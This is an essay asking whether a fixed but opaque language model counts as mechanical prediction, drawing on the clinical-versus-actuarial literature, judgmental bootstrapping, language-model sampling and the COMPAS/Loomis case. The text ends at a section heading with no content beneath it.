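# Whether a fixed but opaque language model counts as mechanical prediction

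## What "mechanical prediction" means, and what a frozen language model is

A parole board has to judge whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release. It can ask a psychologist, who reads the file, talks to the prisoner and gives an opinion. It can use a points table, on which a clerk ticks off facts such as age and earlier convictions, adds up the points and looks up how often past parolees with that total reoffended. For the past few years, it has also been able to paste the file into a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and ask for a prediction. Psychologists call the first method clinical judgment and the second mechanical prediction. They have no settled name for the third. The language model resembles the points table because the numbers inside it are fixed. But it takes in ordinary prose and produces reasons in ordinary prose, and nobody can write out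 the rule that leads from the file to the answer, so it also resembles the psychologist.

Whether a prediction comes from opinion or a table matters in practice, as a study of Pennsylvania's parole board illustrates. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes the study, which J. Carroll and four colleagues published in 1982. Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers saw 1,035 inmates and rated them on matters such as the risk of future crime and the potential for assault. The board made 743 final decisions and departed from the interviewer's recommendation in only one. Within a year, about a quarter of the parolees had failed by the board's own standard. The interviewers' ratings were almost unrelated to who failed. The largest correlation was .06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts that the interviewers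 also had (type of offense, number of convictions, and number of prison-rule violations in the last year inside) reached .22. That is a weak prediction, as Dawes and colleagues admit, though it is in line with earlier formulas, which had reached about .30.

In this literature, the "criterion" is the outcome to be predicted, here failure on parole. "Validity" is the correlation between the predictions and the criterion.

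The distinction between clinical judgment and mechanical prediction goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) stresses that Meehl's question was narrow. Meehl asked whether a rule or a clinician predicts better, given a short list of possible outcomes, such as reoffending or not, and a fixed collection of data about the person. Clinical judgment means combining the facts of a case informally, in a person's head, while mechanical prediction means combining them by a fixed, specified procedure that needs no skilled judgment to apply.

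Both definitions concern how data are combined, which Meehl distinguished from the kind of data used. A clinician can weigh test scores informally, and a formula can use an interviewer's impressions once someone has turned them into ratings. People new to the subject tend to miss this distinction and assume that interviews are clinical and test scores mechanical. In an early study, Wittman (1941) built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Some items required interpretation, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) still classes the scale as mechanical, because only arithmetic remained after the ratings were made. The scale predicted the outcome correctly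 for 90 percent of the 56 patients who went into remission, compared with 52 percent for the psychiatric staff, and for 85 percent of the 139 who did not improve, compared with 49 percent for the staff.

In practice, gathering information is hard to separate from combining it. Dawes and colleagues ask whether a clinician's overall impression, or "gestalt", reported as a single rating, is another input to the formula or combining the clinician has already done. They point out that virtually every input to a statistical model involves some human coding, and they don't settle where the boundary lies. The boundary is even harder to draw when a language model receives a raw interview transcript, because the model codes and combines in one run and leaves no intermediate ratings to inspect.

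Meehl also gave the best-known objection to formulas. A table may show that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg will put this Friday's chance near zero. Meehl agreed that clinicians can spot such exceptions, but replied that someone must still count how often they are right when they overrule the formula.

### Where the definitions part ways

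There is little dispute about what clinical judgment means. Recht remarks that Meehl left the term vague on purpose, to cover whatever informal process goes on in a specialist's head, including decisions the specialist cannot cleanly explain. Published definitions of mechanical prediction do differ. The differences hardly mattered when the methods in question were regression equations and tally sheets, but they matter a good deal for a language model.

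In 1954, Meehl counted a procedure as mechanical if a clerical worker could use it to produce the prediction once the facts had been collected. The clerk needs no training in psychology and no opinion about the prisoner.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl set a stricter standard for the word "actuarial" in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They required an actuarial method to be automatic and to rest on empirically established relations between the data and the outcome. A program can automate clinical judgment without being actuarial in this sense. For example, a programmer can make a machine print, for each answer on a personality test, the interpretation that an experienced clinician would have given. No clinician is involved in the individual case, and the same answer always produces the same interpretation, but nobody has checked whether people who give that answer have the trait described.

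Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), describe a mechanical procedure as one that is well specified, needs no expert judgment once developed, and is fully reproducible. They do not require it to be based on relations with past outcomes. Grove and Meehl were just as permissive four years earlier, listing regression formulas, simple sums in which every fact counts equally, actuarial tables, and computer programs whose predictions are "precisely reproducible (but not necessarily statistically or actuarially optimal)". Under that wording, a bad rule is still mechanical if it always gives the same result for the same data.

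In personnel selection, mechanical prediction is usually contrasted with "holistic" decisions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, defines holistic methods as those that use judgment, insight or intuition instead of a formula "applied the same way for each decision". This consistency is the core feature of mechanical methods. The paper's examples range from adding up scores with equal weights to decision trees derived from data.

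Recht, a specialist in machine learning, translates Meehl's vocabulary into that of computing. He defines a mechanical rule as an algorithm, meaning a well-defined, step-by-step process that turns data into a decision and that a computer can carry out. Actuarial rules are mechanical rules that decide from rates of past occurrences. The rule for a tax credit, for example, is mechanical because it compares a person's income and expenses with a threshold, but it isn't actuarial because the threshold predicts nothing and doesn't come from a table of outcomes. Later, in his mathematical treatment, Recht adds a requirement that he attributes to Meehl's rules, which is that two people with the same data must receive the same prediction.

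Vrieze (2016) combines these versions in *Clinstix*, a set of lecture notes from Meehl's own university, Minnesota. Vrieze uses "mechanical", "actuarial" and "statistical" as synonyms for a formal algorithm that always produces the same outcome from the same input. The algorithm should "preferably" rest on known relationships, which Dawes, Faust and Meehl had required for a method to be called "actuarial".

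We can draw three properties from these texts and check any method of prediction for each. A method has an explicit rule if its makers have written out the procedure so that a clerk could apply it and get the same result. It has outcome-derived weights if its makers set the importance of each fact from past cases whose outcomes they knew. It is repeatable if identical input always gives identical output.

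| Definition | Explicit rule | Outcome-derived weights | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989 ("actuarial") | The procedure must be automatic | Required, as empirically established relations | Follows from being automatic |
| Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000 | Required: well specified, no expert judgment | Not required | Required |
| Grove and Meehl | Formal procedure; a computer program is enough | Not required | Required |
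| Kuncel and colleagues | Algorithm or formula | Not required | Same application to each case |
| Recht, "mechanical" | Step-by-step process that a computer can run | Not required | Required |
| Recht, "actuarial" | As for "mechanical" | Required, as past rates | Required |
| Vrieze | Formal algorithm | Preferred | Required |

A method can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a prison warden might write a points table from his own experience, subtracting ten points for a bad temper and adding five for a steady job. The table is an explicit rule and gives repeatable results, but he didn't derive the points from recorded outcomes. A company might instead train a large program on the histories of 100,000 parolees and end up with something too complicated for anyone to follow. The program's numbers are based on outcomes and it gives the same score each time, but no clerk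 could apply it from a sheet of instructions. Everyone in the table above would call the warden's sheet mechanical or at least automatic. It is less clear whether they would all accept the company's program, because most of them had short formulas in mind and never had to say whether a rule that only a computer can execute is "specified" in the way they meant.

The wording in Kuncel and colleagues also leaves unclear whether applying a procedure in the same way to every case requires getting the same answer when a case is repeated. A regression equation always gives the same answer for the same case, but a procedure with a random step may not. A clerk who rolls a die for each applicant and adds the result to the test score follows one procedure throughout, yet can give the same applicant different scores on different days. Nobody in this literature had a reason to worry about random steps,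 but they matter for language models, which can pick words at random when generating text.

### What the label brings with it

These distinctions matter because "mechanical" is more than a description in psychology. The word also carries a reputation, which rests on a long series of studies comparing predictions made by formulas with predictions made by people.

The first known comparison of mechanical prediction with expert judgment was about parole. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each man, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age, offense and previous record, were favorable, weighting them equally. By Recht's account, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. Recht also compares the tally with prison psychiatrists'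 predictions. The tally was right for 86 percent of the men it marked as safe and 51 percent of those it marked as likely to fail. One psychiatrist was right for 85 and 30 percent, and another for 80 and 51 percent. Grove and Meehl instead report that three psychiatrists did slightly better than the tally on successes and markedly worse on failures. In both accounts, the tally gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left some undecided.

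Burgess's method also shows how loosely people have used the word "actuarial". He weighted every factor equally, at one point each, and expert opinion decided which factors were favorable. He looked at outcomes only afterward, to see how men with each total had fared. Grove and Meehl nevertheless call it an actuarial tally.

By the 1990s many studies had compared human and mechanical prediction, and Grove and Meehl summarize a meta-analysis of 136 of them, which contained 617 separate comparisons. They included any study in English since the 1920s that predicted human behavior or a health-related matter and gave the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical method. The predictions ranged from psychiatric diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. For each study they took the median difference between the two methods, and they counted one method as better only when the gap was about as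 large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. The mechanical method was better in 64 studies, the human judges were better in 8, and the two were roughly even in 64. Grove, Zald and colleagues reported the same collection in full in 2000 and counted 63, 8 and 65. The difference of one study is probably due to a different way of choosing a single representative result for each study, and it doesn't affect the overall finding.

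It is therefore accurate to say that formulas equal or beat experts, but too strong to say simply that they beat them, because nearly half of the studies were draws. Grove and Meehl argue that a draw should count for the formula because formulas are cheaper, which is a fair point about budgets but does not bear on accuracy. Their better argument is that in most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula have more. Grove and Meehl found no pattern, by field or by type of clinician, in the eight studies where the formula lost. Experience and training made little or no difference to how well the clinicians did.

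These 136 studies all date from the last century. Some tested techniques that Grove and Meehl describe as artificial intelligence and pattern recognition, but these were not language models. A company selling predictions from a language model could cite the studies as support if the model counts as a mechanical method, but whether the results apply to it depends on what gave the formulas their advantage and whether a language model has that too.

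Mechanical prediction may do better partly because it is consistent. Kuncel and colleagues review evidence that human judges weight the same facts differently from one candidate to the next, relying on past achievements for one and the interview for another, and that these departures generally add error without adding insight. A perfectly repeatable method avoids at least that error. Another possible reason is good weights. Grove and Meehl found the best results with formulas whose weights statisticians had fitted to data, and somewhat poorer results with plain sums, though they expected the gap to be small. Recht argues that rules built on past rates win almost by definition when predictions are scored by averages, but this argument covers only methods with access to those rates. A language model might have some of one advantage and little of the other, in which case calling it "mechanical"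 would imply more than the evidence supports.

### From training to an answer

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, and each model has a fixed list of them, often 100,000 or more. The program converts each token of the input into a long row of numbers. It multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers, using a very large set of other numbers called weights, and ends with one score for each token on the list. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

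The word "weights" has a different meaning in each of the two fields. In a parole formula, a weight is the number that multiplies a particular fact, so people can find the weight on previous convictions and argue about whether it is too high. A language model has billions of weights, and none of them is assigned to previous convictions. Any effect a prisoner's record has on the output is spread across a great many weights, which the model also uses for unrelated tasks such as writing recipes and conjugating French verbs.

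Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. A training program takes a passage of real text, has the model compute probabilities for each next token, and compares them with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens from books, websites and computer code. Afterward they usually train the model further on sample answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming.

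None of these stages trains the model to predict rearrest, unless a developer deliberately makes that a target. The training text will contain criminology papers, court reports and crime novels, so much of what people have written about who reoffends influences the weights. But the training program corrected the model's predictions of the next token, not its predictions about parolees. This is the main difference from a risk formula, whose makers set the weights by comparing predictions with what the parolees went on to do.

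A language model is frozen once its developers stop training it and release it, meaning that its weights no longer change while people use it. A psychologist may be harsher in April after seeing a parolee fail in March, and may be tired on a Friday, but a frozen model's weights stay the same from case to case and day to day. The prompt, which is the text the user supplies, does change between cases. It contains the instructions and the description of the prisoner, and it can include facts that no points table has a row for, such as a broken leg.

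All of this is arithmetic, and in that sense a language model is fully specified. Meehl's clerk could do the calculation by hand from the printed weights. A model of ordinary design with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for a single token, so a clerk who did one every second without a break would need a little over 6,000 years to finish that token. She would still learn nothing about how the number of convictions had affected the result. So a language model may count as specified if that means the steps exist and a machine can follow them, but not if somebody must be able to state the rule.

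The last stage matters most for repeatability. The computation produces probabilities for the next token, and the program usually turns them into text by sampling. It picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. Suppose the prompt asks whether a man will be rearrested within three years, yes or no, and the model assigns 0.64 to "no" and 0.36 to "yes". If the board submits the file once, it will probably receive a "no". If it submits the identical file a hundred times, it should expect about 36 answers of "yes". Two board members who each submit the file once will receive contradictory answers 46 percent of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.36). The fixed weights determine the probabilities, or very nearly so, but the program still draws each answer at random, much as the clerk rolled a die for each applicant.

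The people who run the model can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely token, though small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic can still change the result. Or they can record the 0.36 itself as the prediction, which gives the board a graded risk instead of a yes or no. Recording the probability is simple when the answer is the first token the model produces. But many current models first generate reasoning, sometimes thousands of tokens long, and sample every token. A different word near the start changes the input to everything after it, so the probability of "yes" at the end depends on the reasoning generated in that run. To get one stable figure, the board would have to run the same file many times and count the "yes" answers.

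## Formulas a clerk can apply, and formulas that copy a judge

The psychologist Theodore Sarbin collected two predictions of how well each of 162 freshmen would do in their first quarter at the University of Minnesota's arts college, which they entered in the autumn of 1939. A clerk made one prediction by putting the student's high school rank and college aptitude test score into a regression equation, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights came from an earlier group of students whose college grades were known. One of five university counselors, four of whom had doctorates, made the other prediction on an eight-point scale. The counselor saw the clerk's two numbers, further aptitude and achievement tests, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory, an interviewer's notes and an eight-page form filled out by the student. The counselor also talked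 to the student before classes began.

The clerk's method is the plainest case of mechanical prediction, with an explicit rule, outcome-derived weights and repeatable results.

Sarbin published the results in 1943. Among the 73 men, the counselors' predictions correlated .35 with actual grades and the equation's correlated .45. Among the 89 women, the figures were .69 and .70. The correlations appear in Meehl's 1954 book, which Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* excerpts at length. Meehl wrote in the book that the two methods did not differ significantly. In 1996, Grove and Meehl called the difference for men significant and put it at 8 percent of the variance in grades. That 8 percent is the gap between the squared correlations (.45² is about .20 and .35² about .12), so the two accounts disagree only about whether chance could explain the difference. Meehl's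 earlier verdict looks safer. With only 73 men, a gap of this size passes the usual 5 percent test only if the counselors' predictions and the equation's correlated with each other at about .9, which is a very close match given how much other information the counselors had. On either account, the counselors' interviews and files gave them no advantage over the equation.

Meehl also describes a larger study, by Melton, that favors the equation more clearly. Fourteen counselors, all graduate students, predicted the grades of 543 freshmen after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. A two-variable equation made significantly smaller errors on average. Eleven counselors did worse than the equation, and the other three did better by margins that chance could explain. Even when counselors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they tended to do worse than the equation, though this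 result was only borderline significant.

Some actuarial rules need even less arithmetic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg devised one for telling psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire. The clerk adds the scores for L (a check on whether people are presenting themselves as too virtuous), Pa (paranoia) and Sc (schizophrenia), then subtracts those for Hy (hysteria) and Pt (anxiety and obsession). The clerk writes "psychotic" if the total is 45 or more and "neurotic" if it is lower. If a patient scores 50, 65 and 70 on the first three scales and 60 and 68 on the other two, the total is 185 − 128 = 57, so the clerk writes "psychotic".

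Dawes, Faust and Meehl's 1989 article reports that the rule classified 70 percent of 861 patients correctly, while 29 clinical psychologists who judged the same profiles averaged 62 percent. Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) reports correlations with the diagnosis: .44 for the rule, .28 for the typical psychologist and .39 for the best one. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the whole profile, which a simple sum should miss, yet the psychologists were less accurate than the sum. The sum may still miss something. Ganzach (1998), returning to the same diagnosis, argues that the fair test of a pattern rule is whether it adds anything to a linear one, and cites earlier evidence that it may.

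### Weights that nobody fitted

Sarbin's equation and the Goldberg rule were both built from data on people whose outcomes were known. Researchers have also treated many procedures with weights from other sources as mechanical.

The oldest formula of this kind is Burgess's 1928 parole tally, which weights every factor equally. Equal weights have a practical advantage, because a formula fitted to one group partly fits chance features of that group and so usually does worse on the next. Grove and Meehl point out that Burgess's tally would lose almost no accuracy this way, since he had 3,000 cases, fixed his list of factors in advance and did not tune the weights.

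Meehl's book reports that the tally was right for 76 percent of the men it marked as safe and 69 percent of those it marked as likely to fail, while Recht reports 86 and 51 percent. Both could be right, because the tally produces only a total and someone has to decide which totals count as safe. Recht's figures would be consistent with a stricter cutoff, which leaves fewer failures among the men marked as safe and puts more successes among those marked as likely to fail. Even a rule that a clerk can apply is incomplete until someone writes down the cutoff.

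Wittman gave unequal weights to the items on her scale for patients receiving electroshock, judging by how often earlier researchers had mentioned each item and how important they had thought it. Grove and Meehl presume that these weights were not the best possible but say this hardly matters with 30 items. The figures in their table work out to about 81 percent correct for the scale and 45 percent for the psychiatrists across all 343 patients. The comparison probably favored the psychiatrists, because a staff meeting also judged the patients' outcomes, and the staff's earlier predictions may have influenced those judgments.

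The fullest defense of such methods came from Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, and "improper" if it gets them another way, such as by intuition, equal weighting or chance. In one example, faculty in his department at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. A regression on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated .38 with those ratings when tested on students it had not been fitted to. Putting the three measures on a common scale and weighting them equally raised the correlation to .48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only .19, though Dawes could make that comparison for just 23 of the students.

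A cruder formula predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Nobody had fitted its weights, plus one and minus one, to data. Only two of 30 happily married couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

Unfitted weights work well partly because fitted weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes says a regression needs 15 or 20 cases for every variable before it does better on new people than equal weights do. The other reason is that fairly different weights often put people in much the same order. Suppose X and Y are two unrelated facts measured on the same scale. One formula counts Y double (X + 2Y) and another counts X double (2X + Y), yet their totals correlate at .80. The correlation is even higher when the facts are positively correlated, as test scores and grades are.

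Mechanical prediction therefore includes more than actuarial prediction, so a language model's predictions can be mechanical even though nobody fitted its weights to rearrests.

The success of improper models supports language models less than it may appear to. In each of Dawes's examples, a person had chosen the relevant facts and decided whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, and the formula only added them up. A language model has very probably learned from its training text that earlier convictions raise the risk of another, but nothing in its design makes it add up the facts of a case or give a conviction the same weight in every file.

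### Copying a judge

Some formulas fall between a fitted equation and a psychologist's opinion because researchers derive them from the psychologist's predictions. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes the method. An expert predicts the outcome for a set of cases, and a researcher runs a regression on those predictions, using the facts the expert saw. The researcher doesn't need to know the actual outcomes, as an ordinary regression would require, because the weights are chosen to best reproduce the expert's predictions.

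Goldberg tried it on the 29 psychologists, each of whom had rated all 861 profiles on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. He fitted a separate equation to each psychologist's ratings, with a weight for each of 11 MMPI scores, and compared both the ratings and the equation's predictions with the actual diagnoses. The equation did better than the psychologist it was fitted to in 25 of the 29 pairs (86 percent), though Dawes gives the number as 26. When Goldberg fitted each equation using a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, it still did better than the psychologist 72 percent of the time.

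A copy can outdo the original because people are inconsistent. Think of a judge's rating as the sum of two parts: a stable policy, which is the average rating she would give if she met the same file many times, and a random error from tiredness, mood or distraction. The error spreads her ratings out without bringing them any closer to the outcome, so it weakens their correlation with the outcome. Her reliability, measured as the correlation between her ratings of the same files on two occasions, equals the share of the variance in her ratings that comes from the policy. The correlation shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, and this gives the formula

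observed validity = validity of the stable policy × √reliability

If the policy has a validity of 0.40 and the judge's reliability is 0.64, her predictions will have a validity of only 0.40 × √0.64 = 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32. An equation that applied her policy exactly every time would reach the full 0.40. Goldberg imagines a psychologist at a suicide prevention center whose predictions have a validity of 0.40, and asks whether it could be raised to 0.50 without collecting outcomes. By the formula, removing all random error would do this if the psychologist's reliability were also 0.64, since 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50.

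Real copies gain less than this because an equation that only multiplies and adds cannot reproduce a judge's sense that two scores together mean more than either alone. A formula in Goldberg's paper separates the two effects and can be applied to the averages for his psychologists. The typical equation had a validity of .31 and correlated .77 with the ratings it imitated. The part of the typical psychologist's judgment that the equation captured contributed .31 × .77, or about .24, to the psychologist's own validity. Any skill outside the equation contributed a little under .05. Replacing the psychologist with the equation lost that contribution but added .07 through greater consistency. The net improvement was small, from .28 to .31.

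Goldberg's result has held up in most later work. Armstrong counts 11 comparisons across several fields. The copies were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Dawes knew of only one published exception. In that study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74 percent of the time on average, and their copies 72 percent. When Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, 72 percent of the copies did better than the officers. Dawes adds that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

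Dawes also doubted that these results arise because the equation keeps the expert's wisdom and discards the noise. If they did, an expert's weights should predict better than random ones. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tested this by generating 10,000 formulas for each of five data sets, choosing the direction of each fact's effect by common sense and its weight at random. The figures below are average correlations with the criterion. The last row comes from a laboratory task in which people learned to estimate values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses.

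| Task | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

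The copies did better than random weights only for the ellipses and, by a small margin, the psychiatric diagnoses. Equal weights did better than the copies every time. So in these tasks, the experts' sense of how much each fact matters added little. It helped a good deal that they knew which facts to consider and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, and any formula with the directions right could use that knowledge.

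In the Illinois row, the equation seems to have removed both random error and some stable habits that did not help, such as reading significance into particular combinations of scores. If random error alone explained the rise from .33 to .50, the judges' reliability would have been about .44, so their ratings of the same files on two occasions would have agreed poorly. Dawes and colleagues say that in this research generally, the consistent part of human judgment that does not fit a weighted sum has usually been unrelated to the outcome.

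### How far a language model is a copy

Goldberg's equations are explicit, perfectly repeatable rules whose weights come from human opinion. A language model's weights also come largely from what people have written, and they stay fixed after training. The model may therefore be a very large copy of a human judge, and may outperform human judges for the same reason the equations do. Studies of 11-variable equations can't settle this, but they show where the analogy is likely to hold and where it fails.

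A language model learns from the text of millions of writers rather than copying one judge, and most of those writers never made a prediction about a parolee or a patient. The closest comparison in Goldberg's data is the "composite judge" he made by averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each profile. It reached .35, better than the typical psychologist (.28) or the typical copy (.31). An equation fitted to the composite did no better (.33), because averaging had already removed most of the noise. If a language model does something like averaging over many writers, it could benefit in the same way.

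Whether a language model acts like a composite judge depends on how people use it. A regression returns the average rating for each kind of case and discards the disagreement around it. Next-token training adjusts the model to match how often each continuation occurs in the text, which preserves the disagreement. If 64 writers in 100 would say that a man will stay out of trouble and 36 that he won't, a model that had learned their habits perfectly would give those answers probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36. Sampling a single answer is then like asking one writer at random. Recording the probability, or averaging many runs, comes much closer to the composite judge.

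Averaging judges' predictions does not correct mistakes they all make. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that a simulation of several judges corrects for their fluctuations and personal quirks but keeps any "common misconceptions" about the evidence. His own results show how much error can remain. The average of 29 trained psychologists stayed at .35, while the Goldberg rule, which a clerk can work out by hand, reached .44.

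In Armstrong's example, experts in the early twentieth century judged corn by its ears to predict the size of the crop. Hughes had them rate 500 ears in a study published in 1917, and their ratings agreed substantially. An equation fitted to a typical expert's ratings matched them closely but had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts themselves were, so the study cannot show whether the equation was better or worse than they were. It does show that predictions can be poor even when experts agree closely and an equation copies their judgments faithfully.

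A 1984 study by Werner and colleagues, also in Armstrong's review, is closer to the parole case. In it, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent in the week after admission. The more suspicious a patient seemed, the more violence the psychiatrists expected (a correlation of .49), but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with actual assaults (−.03). Any formula that copied these psychiatrists would have repeated the error. If a judge's policy correlates negatively with the outcome, applying it more consistently makes the predictions worse. For example, a policy with a validity of −0.20 and a reliability of 0.64 produces an observed validity of −0.16, and removing the noise lowers that to −0.20. Armstrong makes the same point about academic reviewers, saying that researchers with surprising findings should hope for unreliable reviewers because reviewers tend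 to be biased against such findings.

A language model's training text has an advantage over the psychiatrists' ratings because it includes research as well as folklore. A regression on 15 psychiatrists' ratings cannot reveal that suspiciousness is a poor sign of violence, whereas a language model may have been trained on the study that found this, along with many case notes and novels that assume the opposite. Only a test against known outcomes can show which of these influences its answer about a given patient.

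Goldberg's copies probably gained from being simple, since they could only weigh and add. A language model can respond to combinations of facts, which lets it pick up a real exception such as Professor Glotz's broken leg. It can also respond to combinations that mean nothing, and so reproduce the kind of overinterpretation that the equations left out when they copied the Illinois judges.

Armstrong's method would work as well on a language model as it does on a psychologist. A researcher could give the model a few hundred parole files, code the main facts in each, and regress the model's predictions on those facts. Armstrong suggests using more than 100 cases when they come from real records, which would burden a busy psychologist but not a computer. The regression would produce a formula that a clerk could apply and a parole board could dispute. The formula would be mechanical under every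 definition that does not require weights derived from outcomes, whether or not the model itself counts as mechanical. If the formula closely reproduced the model's predictions, the board could use it instead of the model. If not, the board would know that much of what the model does with a file cannot be expressed as a list of weights.

### The objection from the automated clinician

A skeptic can object that this stretches the word "mechanical" too far. Meehl set out to compare opinions with formulas. If recording an opinion in a program makes it a formula, then Goldberg's equations are just 29 automated clinicians, and a program that prints an experienced clinician's interpretation of each test answer is another. Automating a clinician preserves all of the clinician's errors. On this view, a language model is also an automated clinician, and calling its output mechanical gives it a reputation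 that belongs to equations such as Sarbin's.

In Goldberg's study, replacing the typical psychologist with a formula that copied their judgments raised validity from .28 to .31, while a regression fitted to the actual diagnoses reached .46. Most of the best formulas' advantage in that study came from being fitted to outcomes, and automating a clinician's habits does not provide that advantage.

The distinction is still useful, though, because Grove and Meehl's definition rests on reproducibility, which changes what other people can do with a prediction. If a parole board suspects that a program treats young men too harshly, it can change the age in a file, run the file again and attribute any difference to the age. The board can also run the program on 1,000 old cases and count the errors, knowing that next month's cases will go through exactly the same procedure. A psychologist who looks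 at a file a second time may remember it, and she has changed her mind about some things since last year, so her past record is an imperfect guide to her current judgment. A program that copies her judgment also copies her mistakes, but it repeats them consistently, so other people can find them.

This reply sets a low standard. A program that turned the letters of a prisoner's name into a risk score would also be reproducible, so it would be mechanical under Grove and Meehl's wording. The definition is still useful there, because anyone could quickly show that the scores predict nothing. The reply is weaker for a language model that samples its answers. If the board changes the age in a file and the answer changes too, the cause may be the age or the random draw, and the board would need many runs of both versions to tell which. If a program always returns the same answer for the same file,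 the test works even if nobody can read the program's rule.

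## Risk scores that are fitted to outcomes but cannot be read

American courts have long used COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The courts cannot read its formula, which its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats as a trade secret. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS had assessed over a million offenders since 1998. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* says the standard version uses answers to 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. The program turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, and scores of 8 and above count as high risk.

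Eric Loomis challenged that secrecy after a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Prosecutors had accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk on all three scales, which covered pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. Loomis argued on appeal that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check a score's accuracy without knowing how Northpointe had calculated it.

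The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could check the formula's inputs even if he couldn't check the formula itself. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could dispute any of these, or argue that other facts made the score misleading. But the court also barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Reports containing a score must warn judges that the formula is secret and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin offenders. Freeman's law journal note *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) argues that the court failed to protect defendants' due process rights.

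The right to check the inputs is of limited use to a defendant who cannot see how they affect the score. If Loomis had had 11 earlier arrests, he could have corrected the number, but he could not have worked out whether the correction should lower his score. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis said that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it scored everyone alike and then compared men with men and women with women. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the ruling, wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem".

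Secrecy also makes it hard to check COMPAS for the other two properties. Researchers class it as actuarial, which implies outcome-derived weights, but outsiders can't verify how Northpointe set them. They can still compare the scores with later arrests, and a New York study that Abrahamson cites found the recidivism scale 71 percent accurate. As for repeatability, a fixed formula gives the same score for the same answers, but two interviewers may record different answers. A 2007 California study found no sound evidence that evaluators would rate the same person consistently, though a 2010 follow-up called COMPAS reliable. Any such inconsistency would come from gathering the facts, which Meehl distinguished from combining them.

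### Two facts against 137

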